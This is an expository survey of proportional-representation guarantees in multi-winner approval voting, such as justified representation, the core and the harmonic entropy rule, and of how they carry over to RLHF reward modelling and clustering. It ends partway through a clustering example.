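# Representation guarantees from computational social choice and their transfer to machine learning

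## What does a representation guarantee promise?

Computational social choice is a field between computer science and economics that studies how groups make decisions. Its basic object is the voting rule, which takes everyone's preferences and returns one outcome. Much of the field's recent work concerns elections with several winners and what a minority can count on in them. A representation guarantee is a proved statement that, however people vote, every group that is large enough and agrees enough gets a stated minimum from the outcome.

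In a small example election, one hundred voters must fill ten seats. Each voter submits an approval ballot, the set of candidates they find acceptable. The ballots together form the profile, and the ten winners form the committee. Sixty voters approve the candidates a1 to a10, thirty approve b1 to b5, and ten approve c1 and c2. The simplest rule, approval voting, seats the ten candidates with the most approvals. The a-candidates therefore take all ten seats, and the other forty voters have no candidate they approve on the committee.

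Allocating seats in proportion to votes would give the a-candidates six seats, the b-candidates three and the c-candidates one. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (Lackner and Skowron, 2020) discusses a very similar profile and accepts that the one-sided committee is sometimes the right one, for example when a jury picks the finalists of a contest. It is a poor choice for a body that should reflect its electorate. The proportional answer is easy to see here only because any two voters approve either the same candidates or none in common, as if they had voted for party lists. Once a voter can approve a3, b1 and c2 together, voters no longer divide into parties, and we need a definition of what representation they deserve.

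Swedish voters had the same problem in the nineteenth century. Janson (2016), in *Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods*, recounts that Sweden's larger cities each elected several members of parliament at once by choosing the people with the most votes. When parties began to organize, the largest one tended to win every seat. The Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed a remedy in 1894, and the Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele another in 1895. Both wanted voters to keep choosing individual people freely, and both changed how votes were counted to make the results proportional. On the profile above, either method gives six, three and one. Sweden adopted a version of Thiele's method in 1909 to distribute seats within parties. Researchers only began to formally define what such methods guarantee around 2015.

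### Quotas and justified representation

A quota is the number of voters it takes to earn a seat. With n voters and k seats, one natural choice is the Hare quota, n/k, which is 10 voters in the example. Many real elections instead use the Droop quota, the smallest whole number above n/(k+1). Here 100/11 is about 9.1, so the Droop quota is also 10. With any lower quota, such as 9, eleven separate groups could each claim one of the ten seats.

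The choice of quota matters most when there are few seats. If the 100 voters elect a single winner, the Hare quota is 100, so a guarantee based on it constrains the result only when every voter approves of the same candidate. The Droop quota is 51, an ordinary majority. Casey and Elkind (2025), in *Justified Representation*, cover both versions of the standard guarantees and note that the Droop version is always at least as demanding, because it also protects smaller groups.

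*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) introduces the most basic guarantee. A committee provides justified representation (JR) if every group of at least n/k voters who all approve some common candidate includes at least one voter who approves a committee member. The committee a1 to a10 breaks this condition twice. The thirty b-voters are three times the n/k quota and all approve the same five candidates, none of whom has a seat. The ten c-voters also have no approved candidate on the committee, and they just reach the quota, so nine of them would have had no claim.

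Aziz and colleagues showed how to check the condition without examining each of the roughly 17 trillion groups of ten that 100 voters can form. Their method counts, for each candidate, the voters who approve that candidate and have no approved member on the committee. The committee fails if any count reaches the quota and passes otherwise. The example requires 17 counts, one per candidate, which give 30 for each b-candidate and 10 for each c-candidate.

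JR is a weak guarantee. A committee of eight a-candidates, one b-candidate and one c-candidate satisfies it, even though the thirty b-voters get only one seat and proportionality would give them three. Under stronger guarantees, such as extended justified representation (EJR) and the core, a group's claim to representation grows with its size.

JR also has the limit that it protects a group only from being shut out completely. It does not guarantee each member a representative, and no rule always can. Lackner and Skowron show this with an example from earlier work. Twelve voters elect three of four candidates, so a quota is four voters. Each candidate has exactly four supporters, two of whom approve nobody else. Giving every member of all four groups a representative would require electing all four candidates, but there are only three seats. A person can therefore belong to a large, united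 group and get nothing from the outcome, even though the committee satisfies JR. The guarantees that researchers have carried over to machine learning have the same limit, which is easy to forget when a paper's title contains the word "representation".

### What makes it an axiom

So far JR describes one committee for one profile. As an axiom, it requires a rule to provide JR for every profile and every committee size. Approval voting often does so, for example when all 100 voters approve the same ten candidates, but a single counterexample shows that it fails the axiom. Aziz and colleagues give a small one for every committee size from three upwards. There are as many voters as seats, so the quota is one voter. One voter approves a single candidate, and all the others approve the same set of other candidates, which is large enough to fill the committee. Approval voting fills every seat from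 that set, so the first voter has no approved candidate on the committee.

Showing that a rule satisfies an axiom requires a proof that covers all possible profiles. Anyone who uses the rule can then rely on the axiom without knowing anything about the electorate in advance. Machine learning usually measures a system's average performance on a sample of test cases instead, and a system could do well on average and still fail the same minority every time.

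Many of the best-known axioms concern a single winner or ranking and do little to protect groups. The main example is Pareto optimality (PO), which requires that if every voter prefers one candidate to another, the outcome ranks the preferred candidate higher. The natural version for committees rules out a committee if some other committee would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. The committee a1 to a10 passes this test, because any change to it would take a seat from the sixty a-voters. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, state that PO is not a fairness axiom, because an outcome can satisfy it while being ideal for one person and terrible for everyone else.

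JR also has gaps. Suppose that voters elect a single winner, and that each voter approves one candidate whom everybody approves and one personal favourite. A rule that elects the first voter's personal favourite still provides JR with the Hare quota, because only the whole electorate is large enough to object, and it contains one satisfied voter. An axiom such as PO applies when everybody agrees, while JR can apply when a tenth of the voters agree, and a good rule should satisfy both kinds of axiom.

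### From elections to trained models

*Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2024) proposes using proportional voting rules inside AI systems, for instance to combine several language models or to train a model on the judgments of people who disagree. The usual method for training on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains step by step.

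RLHF starts from a language model that can already write fluent text. Annotators read a prompt with two possible answers and mark the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices. The reward model is a function r that gives each answer to a prompt a numerical score, including answers that no annotator has seen. The fit normally relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of answer y beating answer y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

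P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Fitting the reward model means looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

The language model is the policy. For each prompt, it gives every possible answer a probability. The last step of RLHF shifts these probabilities towards answers with high scores, and a penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from the starting model.

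Fitting a reward model measures annotators' preferences, but when annotators disagree, it also settles the disagreement, because it produces one score per answer. Halpern and colleagues say that reward modelling then becomes a form of preference aggregation. The reward model acts as a voting rule, even if its developers never thought of it as one, so it can be judged by the axioms applied to voting rules. Some reward models violate even Pareto optimality (PO).

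### What a transfer has to specify

To apply a guarantee about elections to a trained model, we first have to translate its terms by specifying who the voters are, what the candidates are, what counts as support, and what the procedure selects. The guarantee transfers if the translated statement can still be proved. The table gives the usual translations for the main settings.

| Setting | Voters | Candidates | Support | What is selected |
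|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee election | people | people who stand for a seat | approval | k candidates |
| Clustering | data points | possible cluster centres | closeness | k centres |
| Repeated decisions | people, or models that predict their votes | the alternatives in each round | approval in that round | one alternative per round |
| Reward model | annotators | answers to a prompt | choices between two answers | a score for each answer |
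| Policy | annotators | answers to a prompt | choices between two answers | a probability for each answer |

Other translations are possible, and the choice affects how useful a theorem is. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats written principles as the voters, each voting for whichever of two answers fits it better. PO then means that an answer that fits every principle better gets the higher score, but it doesn't protect a person who rejects the principles. In Bachmann and colleagues' proposal, people are the voters, and the principles are candidates for inclusion in the document that will guide the model.

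The selected items can also be viewpoints. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) studies how to choose a few rankings that proportionally represent a large collection of them. A developer could then train one model for each chosen ranking.

Support probably needs the most care. Lackner and Skowron point out that an approval ballot cannot show whether a voter opposes the remaining candidates or has no view on them, or whether two candidates would work well together. But it does separate acceptable candidates from unacceptable ones, and the definition of JR depends on that distinction, because an unrepresented voter is one with no acceptable candidate on the committee. A choice between two answers does not show whether either is acceptable, since an annotator who picks the better one may dislike both.

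### The assumptions behind the proofs

The original proofs assume that the rule receives every voter's preferences over every candidate, that the list of candidates is finite and fixed, and that any k candidates may form the committee. Elections on paper ballots come close to meeting all three assumptions, but most learning systems do not.

The assumption that preferences are known fails most often. In RLHF, a small sample of people compares a small sample of answers, and Halpern and colleagues stress that the reward model must generalize to new answers, new prompts and new people. When models vote on people's behalf, each ballot is a prediction that may be wrong. A guarantee to groups also requires knowing which judgments came from the same person, and Peters notes that his proposal for RLHF would need datasets that record this. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the same minority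 keeps losing from one prompt to the next.

The assumption of a fixed list of candidates fails when the candidates are texts. A group objects to a committee by pointing to a candidate who should have been on it. If the candidates are all the answers that a language model could write, the list is effectively endless, and the text that would satisfy the group may not have been written yet. The assumption also fails for repeated decisions, because each round brings new alternatives and the system may have to decide before it sees the later ones.

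Free combination matters because many proofs work by exchange. Such a proof starts with a group that has a valid objection, replaces a sitting committee member with the group's candidate, and shows that the rule ranks the new committee above the old one. A reward model does not allow such clean swaps because its scores all come from the same parameters, so raising the score of one answer changes the scores of others. Swaps are also limited for a policy, which has to stay near the model it started from. In repeated decisions, a system cannot choose two alternatives in one round to make up for a group's loss in another.

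Basic clustering keeps all three assumptions and changes only the meaning of support, from approval to distance. A voting rule that a neural network has learned from examples can keep them too. The difficulty is that an axiom applies to every profile, but the network trains on only a sample of them.

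## Which guarantees can always be met, and by which voting rules?

Justified representation (JR) guarantees a group only one seat. Stronger guarantees differ mainly in how much a group's members must agree before the group is entitled to more.

### Guarantees for larger groups

Extended justified representation (EJR), which Aziz and colleagues introduced together with JR, applies to groups that agree on several candidates. A group is ℓ-cohesive if it contains at least ℓ quotas of voters and all its members approve the same ℓ candidates. EJR requires that at least one member of every ℓ-cohesive group approves ℓ or more committee members. In the election with blocks of 60, 30 and 10 voters, the a-voters are 6-cohesive, the b-voters 3-cohesive and the c-voters 1-cohesive. A committee therefore satisfies EJR only if it has six a-candidates, three b-candidates and one c-candidate.

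Although EJR guarantees satisfaction to only one member of each ℓ-cohesive group, it also limits how many voters can be left underrepresented. For any ℓ candidates, the voters who approve all of them but each have fewer than ℓ representatives must make up less than ℓ quotas. Otherwise, they would form an ℓ-cohesive group without a satisfied member.

*Proportional Justified Representation* (Sánchez-Fernández, Elkind and colleagues, 2016) proposed a weaker condition of the same name (PJR), which requires only that the members of an ℓ-cohesive group approve at least ℓ committee members between them. The paper showed that EJR can conflict with another ideal, in which every voter has a representative and every winner represents the same number of voters. In its example, eight voters fill four seats. The first four voters each approve a different candidate from c1 to c4. The other four do the same,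 but they also all approve c5 and c6. Only the committee c1 to c4 gives every voter a representative and every winner exactly two voters to represent. This committee violates EJR because the last four voters are a 2-cohesive group, making up two quotas and sharing two candidates, yet each of them approves only one winner. It satisfies PJR because together they approve all four winners. The choice between EJR and PJR depends on how much a voter who already has one representative benefits from a second.

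Both conditions offer little to groups that fall just short of being cohesive. Brill and Peters (2023), in *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting*, noticed that the existing proofs of EJR used only one losing candidate whom the whole group approves, rather than all ℓ shared candidates. EJR+ therefore requires that any ℓ quotas of voters who all approve the same unelected candidate include a voter with at least ℓ representatives. For example, suppose two voters are filling two seats, and one approves c1 and c2 while the other approves c1 and c3. The committee of c2 and c3 satisfies EJR because the voters share only one candidate, but it violates EJR+ because both approve c1, who lost, and neither has two representatives.

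Full justified representation (FJR) relaxes the need for agreement differently, by letting a group's members approve different parts of the set of candidates they propose. A group may propose any set T if it has at least one quota of voters for each candidate in T. If every member approves at least β candidates in T, some member must approve at least β candidates on the committee. *Strengthening Proportionality in Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (2026) explains the difference from EJR by the order of two steps. FJR adds up what each member gets from the proposal and then takes the minimum over members, while EJR takes the minimum over members for each candidate and then adds up these minimums.

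The core allows the same proposals but compares T with the committee separately for each member. A group has a valid objection if it is large enough to claim |T| seats and every member approves more candidates in T than in the committee. The core consists of all committees with no valid objection.

An example scaled up from Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, shows that a committee can satisfy EJR and still be outside the core. Eighty voters fill eight seats, so a quota is ten voters. Twenty voters approve x1, x2 and y, another twenty approve x1, x2 and z, and the remaining forty approve w1 to w6. The committee of x1, x2 and all six w-candidates satisfies EJR, because the first forty voters agree on only two candidates and both have seats. But those forty voters are half the electorate, so they are entitled to four seats. If x1,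 x2, y and z filled those seats, each of the forty would have three representatives instead of two. The committee is outside the core for this reason, and it violates FJR for the same reason.

Every core committee satisfies FJR. FJR implies EJR, which implies PJR, which implies JR. EJR+ also implies EJR, but neither EJR+ nor the core implies the other. The committee in the 80-voter example satisfies EJR+ but is not in the core, while the committee of c2 and c3 in the two-voter example is in the core but violates EJR+.

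### Rules that satisfy EJR

Thiele's method of 1895, now known as Proportional Approval Voting (PAV), gives every possible committee a score. Each voter adds 1 point for the first committee member they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, so a voter who approves u members contributes the harmonic number H(u) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/u. PAV selects the committee with the highest total.

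In the 60/30/10 election, the blocks share no candidates, so we can list how many points each further seat would add:

| Block | 1st seat | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 a-voters | 60 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 10 | 8.6 |
| 30 b-voters | 30 | 15 | 10 | 7.5 | 6 | – | – |
| 10 c-voters | 10 | 5 | – | – | – | – | – |

The ten largest entries are the first six in the top row, the first three in the middle row and the first in the bottom row. PAV therefore elects six a-candidates, three b-candidates and one c-candidate, with a score of 212. Approval voting would elect ten a-candidates, and their PAV score is about 176.

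A swap argument proves that PAV satisfies EJR on every profile. Suppose that at least ℓ × n/k voters all approve the same ℓ candidates, but each voter has fewer than ℓ representatives. Then at least one of those candidates is not on the committee. Adding that candidate raises the PAV score by at least 1/ℓ for each of these voters, so the total rises by at least n/k.

The committee now has one member too many. A voter with u representatives would lose 1/u of a point if any one of them left. Summed over all k+1 members, these losses come to at most one point per voter, or n in total. Removing the member whose departure lowers the score least therefore loses at most n/(k+1) points, which is less than n/k. The swap raises the score, so PAV could not have chosen the original committee. The argument uses only one unelected candidate whom everyone in the group approves, so it also proves EJR+.

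Finding the committee with the best PAV score is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in all large elections. The Method of Equal Shares avoids this problem by filling seats one at a time. *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (Peters and Skowron, 2019) introduced it as Rule X. Each voter starts with one unit of money, and each seat costs one quota. In every round, the method elects the candidate whose supporters can cover the cost with the lowest maximum payment. Supporters pay equal amounts, except that those with less money left pay all they have. The method collects the payments and repeats until no group can afford another candidate. It can stop with seats still empty, so users need a second rule to fill them.

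In the 60/30/10 election, a seat costs 10 units. The 60 a-voters can buy one by paying 1/6 each, the 30 b-voters by paying 1/3 each, and the 10 c-voters by paying 1 each, which is all they have. The method first elects six a-candidates, which uses up the a-voters' money, and then three b-candidates and one c-candidate.

The method satisfies EJR+ because voters with too few representatives still have enough money to elect a candidate they all approve. Suppose that ℓ quotas of voters all approve a losing candidate and each ends up with fewer than ℓ representatives. As long as none of them has paid more than 1/ℓ for any candidate, each has at least 1/ℓ left, and together they can buy the shared candidate for 1/ℓ each. The method would elect this candidate before charging any of them more than 1/ℓ for another, and it cannot stop while they can still afford the candidate. Several cities in Poland,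 Switzerland and the Netherlands now use the method for participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money.

Brill and Peters also built a rule directly from the definition of EJR+. Their Greedy Justified Candidate Rule counts ℓ down from k to 1. At each value, it elects any candidate with at least ℓ quotas of supporters who each have fewer than ℓ representatives so far. In the example, it elects the six a-candidates at ℓ = 6, the three b-candidates at ℓ = 3 and a c-candidate at ℓ = 1. Rules that satisfy FJR in polynomial time (the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size) came later. In August 2026, Frank and Jannik Peters published one, a modified version of the greedy rule, and Ai independently published another.

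### The search for core committees

Aziz and colleagues defined the core for approval ballots and found that none of the rules they studied always produced a core committee. They left open whether every election has one. Peters and Skowron showed that no rule can always produce a core committee if it judges committees only by how many representatives each voter gets, as PAV does. *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* (Peters, 2025) gives this result as the reason the question was hard.

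Before 2025, the positive results covered special cases. *Approval-Based Apportionment* (Brill, Gölz and colleagues, 2019) proved that core committees exist when people vote for parties that can each fill any number of seats. For ordinary candidates, the only general result Peters knew of was for committees with three seats.

Peters then proved that every PAV committee with up to seven seats is in the core. He takes a PAV committee and a rival proposal T, and adds up the score changes from every swap that replaces a member outside T with a new candidate from T. No swap can raise a PAV committee's score, so the sum cannot be positive. A computer enumeration of the possible ballots showed that each voter who prefers T adds a large positive amount to the sum, so there must be fewer of these voters than the core requires for a proposal of T's size. With eight seats, at least one of the committees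 with the top PAV score is in the core, but others with the same score may not be. The committee in the 80-voter example above is outside the core even though it ties for the top score of 158.

PAV can also fail to satisfy the core when there is no tie. *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) gives an example with three voters and 18 seats. Two voters approve the same ten candidates, and each also approves one candidate that nobody else does. The third voter approves eight others. PAV elects the ten shared candidates and the third voter's eight. But the first two voters are two thirds of the electorate, so they are entitled to twelve seats. They could fill these with the ten shared candidates and their two individual ones, which would give each of them eleven representatives instead of ten.

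Other researchers looked for an election with no core committee. In *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) showed how to determine whether one exists for a fixed number of candidates and seats, using an optimization problem over the shares of voters who cast each possible ballot. Such an election exists exactly when the optimum is at least zero.

Becker and colleagues' May 2026 work on seven voter types started from committees that may contain fractions of candidates, for which mathematicians already knew that the core is never empty. With up to five different ballots, they could always turn such a solution into a real committee that gives every voter at least their fractional total of approved candidates, rounded down. With six ballots, this can fail. One example has two separate triangles with a voter at each corner and a candidate on each side, and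 each voter approves the candidates on the two sides that meet at their corner. Half of each candidate gives every voter exactly one representative and takes up three seats, but no three whole candidates represent all six voters. The team used a computer to handle such exceptions, sorting through 50 types for six ballots and almost 55,000 for seven. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (Goel, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) then covered elections with eight voters. The general proof followed the same month.

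### Payments that rule out objections

In September 2026, Becker and colleagues proved that the core is never empty. Their proof attaches payments to a committee as a certificate that no group can object. Every voter has one unit of money and divides it between the committee members they approve and a reserve. The payments must meet four conditions:

- P1: Each voter's payments and reserve add up to one unit.
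- P2: Each voter's reserve is at least as large as any single payment by that voter.
- P3: The supporters of each losing candidate have less than one quota in reserve between them.
- P4: Each committee member receives at most one quota in payments.

Such payments exist for the 6/3/1 committee. Suppose each voter splits their money into equal shares, one for each of their representatives and one kept in reserve. An a-voter has six representatives and keeps 1/7, a b-voter keeps 1/4 and a c-voter keeps 1/2. The supporters of a losing a-candidate then hold 60/7, or about 8.6, in reserve. Those of a losing b-candidate hold 30/4 = 7.5, and those of the losing c-candidate hold 10/2 = 5. All three amounts are below the quota of 10, so P3 holds. Elected a-, b- and c-candidates receive these same amounts, respectively, so P4 holds too.

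To see why the conditions rule out every objection, suppose that a group prefers some proposal T. We draw up a hypothetical bill for each member, covering the candidates in T whom that member approves. The bill lists the member's current payment for each of these candidates who already has a seat, and the member's whole reserve for each one who lost.

The bill is at least one unit. The member approves more candidates in T than in the committee, so we can pair each approved candidate that T drops from the committee with a different approved newcomer and have at least one newcomer left over. By P2, each paired newcomer costs the member at least as much as the dropped candidate did. The leftover newcomer adds the reserve. The bill is therefore at least the current payments plus the reserve, which together equal one unit by P1.

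The group's bills therefore add up to at least one unit per voter. By P4, each sitting member in T collects at most one quota, and by P3, each newcomer collects less than one quota, so the bills add up to less than one quota per candidate in T. This means the group has fewer voters than it needs to be entitled to T, and its objection is invalid.

Such payments certify a property stronger than the core, which the paper calls core+. In a core+ committee, no group can object even if voters may join with a fraction of their weight and propose fractions of candidates. A committee satisfies core+ exactly when payments that meet all four conditions exist. Core+ implies both EJR+ and FJR, so it joins the two branches that the ordinary core leaves separate. EJR+ follows from P1, P2 and P3. By P1 and P2, a voter with fewer than ℓ representatives keeps at least 1/ℓ in reserve. If ℓ quotas of such voters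 shared a losing candidate, they would together hold a full quota in reserve, which P3 forbids.

Well-known rules meet some of the conditions:

| Rule | Conditions it always meets | Guarantee | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Equal Shares | P1, P3, P4 | EJR+ | yes |
| PAV | P1, P2, P3 | EJR+ | only by local search |
| Harmonic entropy rule | P1, P2, P3, P4 | core+ | only by local search |

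The Method of Equal Shares can leave voters with no reserve, which violates P2. PAV's natural payments are the equal ones from the example. They always satisfy P3, by the swap argument, but they can violate P4. In the 80-voter committee, each of the first forty voters has two representatives, so each pays 1/3 to x1, 1/3 to x2 and keeps 1/3. Both x1 and x2 then receive 13.3, although a seat costs 10. If we cut these payments to the permitted maximum, the forty voters keep at least 20 units in total, so the supporters of y or the supporters of z hold at least 10, which violates P3. No choice of payments works for this committee, because it is not in the core.

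### How the harmonic entropy rule works

Like PAV, the new rule favors even payments, but it makes P4 a hard limit. It scores uneven payments using harmonic entropy, which Becker and colleagues designed so that the swap argument would still work.

Suppose a voter divides the unit into parts of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. What the paper calls the Robin Hood operator adds a fourth part and fills it by trimming the largest parts until they are level with the new one. The result is 5/18, 5/18, 1/6 and 5/18. Repeating the step eventually makes all the parts equal. Two requirements then determine the score:

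- A division into d equal parts scores H(d−1), which is PAV's score for a voter with d−1 representatives.
- Each step raises the score by the size of the largest part before the step.

Reaching six equal parts takes three steps here, so the original division scores H(5) − 1/2 − 5/18 − 5/24, or about 1.30, while three equal parts would score 1.5.

For each committee, the rule finds the payments with the highest total score that satisfy P1, P2 and P4. It then selects the committee with the highest total. P3 is not imposed, so it needs a proof. Suppose it fails, so that the supporters of some losing candidate hold a quota or more in reserve. If the candidate joins the committee and each supporter makes one Robin Hood step, paying the new part to the candidate, the total rises by the sum of the supporters' reserves, because a voter's reserve is their largest part. If the candidate would then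 receive more than a quota, a mixture of the old and new payments respects the limit and still raises the total by at least a quota. Removing some member of the enlarged committee lowers the total by at most n/(k+1). As with PAV, the swap therefore increases the total, which contradicts the choice of committee.

In the 80-voter election, P4 changes the winner. The committee with six w-candidates has a PAV score of 158, but the limit makes its payments uneven, which lowers its value to about 151.3. The committee of x1, x2, y, z and four w-candidates can use equal payments, so it keeps its score of about 156.7. The harmonic entropy rule selects this second committee, which gives each half of the electorate four seats.

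Finding the best committee under this rule is NP-hard, but the proof works for any committee that no single swap improves by much. The paper's algorithm starts from any committee and keeps making swaps as long as each brings a large enough gain. For ten seats it needs at most 644 swaps, however many people vote, and it evaluates each swap by solving linear programs. It always finds a core+ committee in polynomial time. The exact rule also satisfies Pareto optimality (PO), but the faster search does not guarantee it. Becker and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Chris Dong that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee PO together with even JR, unless P = NP.

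The theorem also holds for the Droop quota, and the same search finds a committee in the Droop core. The existence proof for the Hare quota has also been written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found both the rule and the proof during a long interactive session. The researchers first asked it for an approximate result, and it reached a factor of about 2.065. They then repeatedly asked for better bounds and other approaches, which led it to the entropy idea. The researchers suggested aiming for core+, checked and rewrote the proofs, and worked out extensions. The research group Epoch AI had included the question in its collection of problems for AI models, under the title *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*. The task was to find an election with an empty core, which the theorem shows cannot exist. Epoch AI classes the solution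 as joint human and AI work. Peters told Epoch AI that he doubted the team would have found the proof without the model, but that the model did not seem able to solve the problem from a simple prompt.

### Where the theorem stops

Even with approval ballots, slightly stronger guarantees can be impossible to meet. The strict core allows an objection when one member of a group gains and nobody in it loses. Becker and colleagues' May paper gives an example with four voters, two seats and a separate favourite for each voter. Whichever two favourites win, the other two voters make up a quota and can propose one of their own favourites. One of them gains and the other is no worse off, so the strict core is empty. Average justified representation requires the members of an ℓ-cohesive group to have ℓ representatives on average. *Likelihood of the Existence of Average Justified Representation* (2025)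 notes that this is also impossible in some elections.

The ordinary core can be empty once voters value their approved candidates differently. Under additive utilities, each voter gives every candidate a number and values a committee at the sum of its members' numbers. Suppose six voters fill three seats, so a quota is two voters. Three of them care only about a, b and c. The first ranks them a, b, c, the second b, c, a and the third c, a, b, and each gives 3, 2 and 1 points in that order. The other three voters have the same kind of cycle over d, e and f. One of the two groups gets at most one of its candidates elected. If that candidate is a, the second and third voters both prefer c, and together they form a quota that can claim a seat for c. The same happens with b or c, so every committee faces an objection.

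*Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) extends harmonic entropy to this setting and to candidates with different costs. Its guarantee is weaker than the core. It scales utilities so that no candidate is worth more than one point to any voter, and rules out only objections that would give every member of the group at least one more point. In the cyclic example, two voters who replace a with c each gain less than a point, so the guarantee does not rule out their objection. With approval ballots, all gains are whole numbers, so the guarantee is equivalent to the core. The theorem therefore shows that the core is never empty when candidates have unequal costs and voters count their approved winners, a case that Peters had listed as open a year earlier. If voters instead care about the total money spent on projects they approve, the core can be empty.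 *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) uses payments to define versions of EJR+ and core+ for additive utilities.

Another response to an empty core is to count an objection only if it would raise every objecting voter's utility by more than a factor of α, which gives one kind of approximate core. PAV achieves α = 2 for approval ballots. *Fair Multiwinner Elections with Allocation Constraints* (2023) cites the result that this is the best possible factor for rules that, like PAV, maximize a sum of identical concave functions of voters' utilities. The factor for the Method of Equal Shares grows with the logarithm of the number of seats. For additive utilities in general, a committee with α = 9.27 always exists.

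The other kind keeps the required gain the same but requires the objecting group to be β times larger. For approval ballots, the best proven β fell from 16 to 3.651 in 2025 and then to 2 in September 2026, when Lin and Wang analysed Phragmén's sequential rule. The exact theorem has replaced these bounds as the answer to whether a stable committee exists, but they still limit how badly a simpler rule can fail. For voters with arbitrary preferences over committees, as long as extra members never make a committee worse, the proven factor is 32.

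Rankings matter here because each choice between two answers in RLHF is a fragment of a ranking. Nguyen, Song and Lin (2025), in *A few good choices*, point out that defining a core for ranked ballots requires extending preferences over candidates to preferences over sets. Under a simpler condition, a committee is stable if there is no outside candidate whom a quota of voters prefers to every committee member. Even this condition can be impossible to meet. In the cyclic example, the two objecting voters rank c above all three winners. If an objection needs the support of 9.8217 quotas of voters, a stable committee always exists.

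Nguyen and colleagues instead fix the size of the objecting group at half the electorate. They prove that every election has a set of at most five candidates such that no majority of voters prefers an outside candidate to every member of the set. *Winning in the Limit* (2026) reports that earlier work had lowered the bound from 32 to 6, and that three candidates may be enough. The guarantee protects majorities, so it offers little to a group the size of the b-voters.

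The philosopher Michael Dummett proposed a guarantee for minorities, proportionality for solid coalitions, in 1984. If ℓ quotas of voters all rank the same set of candidates above everyone else, in any order, at least ℓ of those candidates must win, or the whole set if it is smaller. The single transferable vote, which Ireland uses, always satisfies this. But a voter who ranks even one outsider above any of these candidates no longer counts towards the coalition. Brill and Peters's stronger axiom, rank-PJR+, also covers groups that include such voters. The single transferable vote violates it, while the expanding approvals rule satisfies it. That rule works down the ballots one rank at a time, treats every candidate ranked so far as approved, and lets supporters pool their money to buy seats.

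## What do the guarantees become when the voters are data points to be clustered?

Clustering groups similar data points together, without labels that identify the correct groups. The most common kind chooses k centres and assigns every point to the nearest one. A city could cluster its residents' home addresses to decide where to build k parks, and a researcher could cluster patients' records to find k typical cases.

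In clustering, data points replace voters, possible centres replace candidates, and closeness replaces approval, so each point ranks the possible centres by distance. Unlike ballots, distances obey the triangle inequality, which means that the direct way between two places is never longer than a detour through a third. Two points near the same centre are therefore near each other, and most proofs about fair clustering depend on this.

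### How k-means can fail large groups

The best-known clustering method, k-means, searches for the centres that minimize the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. Suppose that 100 points lie on a line and we need to choose four of them as centres. There are 33 points at position 0, 32 at position 1, 32 at position 2, and one each at positions 1000, 2000 and 3000.

The best k-means solution puts a centre on each of the three isolated points and leaves the other 97 points to share the fourth, at position 1. The sum of squared distances is 65, because 65 points are one unit from their centre. Removing the centre from any isolated point would add about a million to that sum.

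The Hare quota is 25 points, so each of the three large groups is big enough to be entitled to its own centre. Centres at 0, 1, 2 and 2000 would give all 97 points a centre at distance 0, but the sum of squared distances would be about two million. The problem persists without squaring. The sum of plain distances is 65 for the first solution and 1,998 for the second, and the largest distance is 1 for the first and 1,000 for the second.

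*Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) describes a less extreme case in which a city builds three parks. A third of the residents live in a spread-out suburb, and the rest live in two small, dense neighbourhoods that are close to each other and far from the suburb. Minimizing total distance can put two parks in the suburb and leave the dense neighbourhoods to share one.

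### Proportional fairness and the α-core

Chen and colleagues call a set of centres proportional if no group of at least n/k points has a possible centre that is closer to every member than any chosen centre is. The approximate version counts only large improvements. A set X of k centres is in the α-core if there is no group S of at least n/k points and no possible centre y for which

α · d(i, y) < d(i, X) for every point i in S.

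Here d(i, X) is the distance from i to its nearest centre in X. Some papers call this condition α-proportional fairness. In the 100-point example, the k-means solution is outside the α-core however large α is, because the 33 points at position 0 could reduce their distance from 1 to 0.

In committee elections, the core also covers objections in which ℓ quotas of voters propose ℓ candidates. The clustering definition can omit these because, if ℓ quotas of points all gain from ℓ new centres, at least one of those centres is the nearest new one for a full quota, and that quota has a valid objection with that centre alone. This also means that the guarantee does not grow with the size of a group. If the quota is ten, sixty points at one location are entitled to one centre there, just as ten points would be. In this respect the α-core resembles justified representation (JR).

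Anyone can check a finished clustering quickly. For each possible centre y, we divide each point's distance to its current centre by its distance to y, and take the ⌈n/k⌉-th largest of these ratios. The largest of these values over all y is the factor that the clustering achieves. A random sample of the points is enough for an approximate check.

Jon Kleinberg's impossibility theorem of 2002 does not rule out proportional fairness. The theorem shows that no clustering function can satisfy three axioms at once: its output does not depend on the unit of distance, it can produce every partition, and it keeps its partition when clusters become tighter and move further apart. These axioms compare a function's outputs on different inputs, while proportional fairness concerns how well one clustering serves large groups.

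Exact proportional fairness can be impossible for another reason. Chen and colleagues proved this with a version of the cyclic election in which six voters fill three seats. Six points form two trios that are extremely far apart. Each trio has three possible centres nearby, at these distances:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
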